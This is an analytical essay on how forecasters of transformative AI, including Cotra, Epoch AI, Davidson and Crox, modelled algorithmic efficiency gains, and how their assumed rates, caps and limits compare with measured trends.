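A forecaster who expects efficiency to triple every year and one who expects a tenfold gain in the first year, then steeply declining yearly gains, would predict similar total gains by year four (81-fold and 75-fold). By year ten, the first would predict a 59,000-fold gain and the second less than 100-fold. Even with the gentle decline, a threefold gain in the first year would lead to only about 1,300-fold after ten years.

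### Cotra's constant rate

Cotra's 2020 report assumed that algorithms would become more efficient at a constant rate. She estimated in several ways how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. For each method, she chose how long better algorithms would take to halve the compute required. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives these halving times as 2 to 3.5 years, equivalent to efficiency gains of 41% to 22% a year.

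Cotra started from faster figures and deliberately slowed them down. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. She also used a colleague's summary of Grace's survey, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months. In passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she gives three reasons to expect slower progress towards transformative AI:

- The measured tasks were narrow and had clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the scores.
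- Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so researchers could only make one cheaper indirectly, by improving systems such as image classifiers and hoping that the gains carried over.
- A transformative model might need several abilities, such as vision, language and movement, and halving its cost might require progress on all of them.

She added that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that others might reasonably adjust the figures more, less or in the opposite direction.

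Her rate now looks much too slow. Astral Codex Ten compares the 1.3-fold a year she assumed with Epoch AI's later figure of 3-fold. When growth in spending and cheaper chips are included, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year under her assumptions and 10.7-fold under the later figures.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, beyond the models of 2020. By a rough calculation, covering that distance takes 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. Correcting only the efficiency rate gives 8.3-fold growth and 13 years, so efficiency accounts for most of the difference in this simple version. Cotra's real model is more complicated, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly later on.

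Efficiency gains account for a smaller share of the forecast in a fuller model. John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model produced the often-quoted date of 2030 for full economic automation. Crox assumed faster growth in both compute and efficiency, which moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from lowering the amount of effective compute that full automation would require, on the grounds that AI systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This second change is a judgement about how close AI already was to full automation, not about how fast algorithms improve.

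### How much of the error came from caution

Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, writes that Cotra's timeline may have been more than a decade too long because she underestimated software progress. She lowered Hernandez and Brown's measured trend from 1.68-fold a year to 1.3-fold, while Epoch AI's rate is 3-fold. Keeping the measured trend would have closed only about 30% of the gap, on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% arose because the trend came from image classifiers, which had improved more slowly than language models later did.

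Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that AlexNet's score was an easy target on which researchers had already made the easy gains. This explains only part of the difference, because the pace varied more between tasks than between accuracy targets, as forecasters could already see in 2020. Besides the rapid gains in translation, Forethought lists doubling times that OpenAI's researchers calculated for Go (4 months) and the video game Dota (25 days). It notes that these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods.

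Cotra's preference for the image record was sensible because it was the longest. A doubling every 25 days would be a gain of about 25,000-fold a year, which no one would extrapolate for decades. Still, the differences between tasks suggested that the rate from one benchmark might not apply to another kind of AI.

Cotra would have done better to widen her range than to lower her central estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed her report two years later, argued that it was overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute as fixed values rather than distributions that could change over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Her arguments for slower progress did not rule out a substantial chance of faster progress, but her model gave it a low probability.

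Other forecasters underestimated the rate too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' median answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years. That was shorter than Cotra's, but more than twice the nine months that Epoch AI published for image classifiers soon afterwards.

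The superforecasters' answers did not produce a better date, even though they were closer to the truth on one input. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, because they expected spending to grow much more slowly and hardware prices to fall more slowly. For example, they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years. The superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's model, so 2090 was not their own prediction.

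### Whether the error says anything about the future

Cotra underestimated how fast efficiency would grow in the first half of the 2020s, but this does not mean the faster rate will last. A forecaster who had trusted the trend in linear programming in 2003 would have overestimated later gains.

This reply is correct, but it does little to support her forecast. At 30% a year, efficiency grows about 2,600-fold between 2020 and 2050. If it instead triples each year, it passes that level in early 2027. Even if progress then stopped permanently, her figure for efficiency would still be too low for every year until 2050.

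The reply is a stronger objection to extrapolating 3-fold or 10-fold growth for another decade now. Larger training runs may account for some of the recent gain, because they made existing methods more valuable. Using the full measured rate for 2020 to 2025 would have worked in Cotra's model because compute was growing quickly, but that rate would be too high for a period when compute grew slowly.

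Her reasons for caution also remain partly untested. Most measurements still use benchmarks that companies train their models to do well on. Nobody can measure how fast the cost of a transformative model falls until someone trains one and others make it cheaper.

### Epoch AI's cap

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate until it approaches a cap. The baseline rate, which comes from image classifiers, is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold) in the main text but 0.55 (3.5-fold) in the technical appendix.

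The model then multiplies this rate by a factor for how well progress in image recognition transfers to transformative AI. The factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff and has a median of about 0.66. This lowers the typical rate to between 1.8-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI made the same kind of downward adjustment as Cotra, but with a range of values instead of a single one.

The reason Epoch AI gives for the cap is simply that exponential growth is unlikely to continue forever. Its size also comes from the staff poll. The published distribution has a median of about 5.2 orders of magnitude, or 160,000-fold, and an 80% range from roughly 2 to 12 orders of magnitude. Efficiency A follows

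A = L × (1 − e^(−V/L))

where L is the cap and V is the gain that constant growth would have produced since 2022. When V is a tenth of the cap, A is still 95% of V, so the cap has hardly any effect. When V equals the cap, A is 63% of it, and when V is three times the cap, A is 95% of it.

This makes the gains stop abruptly. With the median cap and growth of 2.3-fold a year, efficiency stays within about 5% of the exponential trend until 2033 and comes within 5% of the cap by 2038. Progress in linear programming stopped almost as suddenly. The model does not include a case where gains shrink slowly over decades, as they may have in compilers.

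The cap has little effect on the model's main result. Epoch AI's default settings gave a 57% chance that enough effective compute for transformative AI would be available by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median date was 2029, when a typical simulation would still be far below the cap. The probability rose by only six percentage points between 2050 and 2100 because by then efficiency had usually stopped growing and spending had reached its own limit. Epoch AI presented these numbers to illustrate what extrapolation implies, not as its researchers' overall view.

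The poll can also help judge longer extrapolations. Tripling efficiency every year for a decade requires the limit on total gains to be at least 4.8 orders of magnitude, which has about a 55% chance under Epoch AI's distribution. Tenfold growth a year for a decade requires a limit of at least 10 orders of magnitude, which has about a 16% chance. These probabilities reflect only the opinions of a small group in 2023, but ten more years of tenfold growth would require a limit well above what that group thought likely.

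### How far away the limits might be

A cap would be more convincing if it came from a physical or biological argument. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to derive one from the human brain. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP and compare this with a hypothetical future model that takes 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person at learning, which would leave room for at least that much improvement.

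The brain is probably not the limit either. Davidson and colleagues point out that people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and that AI systems could learn from much better material. Brains also have to fit biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Evolution is a blind search, and people differ considerably in ability, so better designs seem possible. Davidson and colleagues estimate that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of efficiency, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

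The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the assumed training run. If a model with the same abilities took only 10^27 FLOP, the gap with the brain would be three orders of magnitude. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are informed guesses, since nobody has built a learning system more efficient than a brain in every respect. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

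| Limit on further gains | Time to reach it at 3-fold a year | Time to reach it at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 orders of magnitude (Epoch AI's median cap) | 11 years | 5 years |
| 9 orders (low end, Davidson and colleagues) | 19 years | 9 years |
| 13 orders (midpoint) | 27 years | 13 years |
| 17 orders (high end) | 36 years | 17 years |

Epoch AI counts from 2023, while Davidson and colleagues count from their imagined model. Despite this difference, the table shows that a faster measured rate both helps and hurts an optimistic forecast, because faster gains reach the limits sooner. At 3-fold a year, every limit in the longer range is at least 19 years away and has little bearing on the next decade, but at 10-fold a year, the lowest is only nine years away.

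However, a distant limit does not make fast progress likely. Davidson and colleagues set aside human constraints, and they add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit. Their estimate can count against a forecast that exceeds the limit, but it doesn't support any particular rate of progress below it.

### Rates that depend on research inputs

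Davidson's 2023 model calculates efficiency growth from the projected growth of research inputs instead of assuming a fixed rate. It sets r, the returns to research effort, at 1.25. Before the world fully recognizes AI's economic potential, research inputs in the model grow by about 20% a year, which raises efficiency by about 25% a year. That rate is close to Cotra's and was too low for the same period.

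A model that includes research effort can therefore still fail if its estimate of how fast effort will grow is wrong. When Crox updated Davidson's model, he left r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year. He chose 2.4 because 2.4^1.25 is about 3, which matches Epoch AI's measured rate of efficiency growth.

Crox could have matched that rate by leaving the growth of inputs at a fifth a year and raising r to about 6. Both versions fit the past equally well, but their forecasts would differ if labs expanded more slowly. If research inputs grew by a fifth each year from now on, efficiency would eventually grow by about 25% a year with an r of 1.25, but would keep tripling each year with an r of 6. Crox's choice is more plausible, since staff at the leading labs have grown at about the pace he assumed.

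In his scenarios, Crox also had algorithmic progress slow from 2025. He expected the cost of data centres to slow the growth of training compute, and he slowed algorithmic progress by half as much in case the supply of good researchers also grew more slowly. The figure of one half was his own judgement.

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also makes efficiency depend on research inputs. Experiments need both computing power and coding work, and better research judgement makes each experiment more useful. Improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises, so efficiency grows more slowly if investment in computing power and staff slows down. Its growth can speed up again once AI systems take over the coding and later help choose the experiments.

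Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate progress as a straight line over time, at least until AI systems can do most of the coding. They argue that in 1990, extending Moore's law would have predicted chip progress better than a forecast based on expected investment. Erdil and colleagues' results give this some support, because adding research effort to their equations often did not improve the fit.

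But a straight line is no guide to efficiency gains once investment stops growing steadily. Most people who favour the straight line accept that a collapse in AI spending would break the trend. If so, a moderate slowdown in spending should at least slow the gains.
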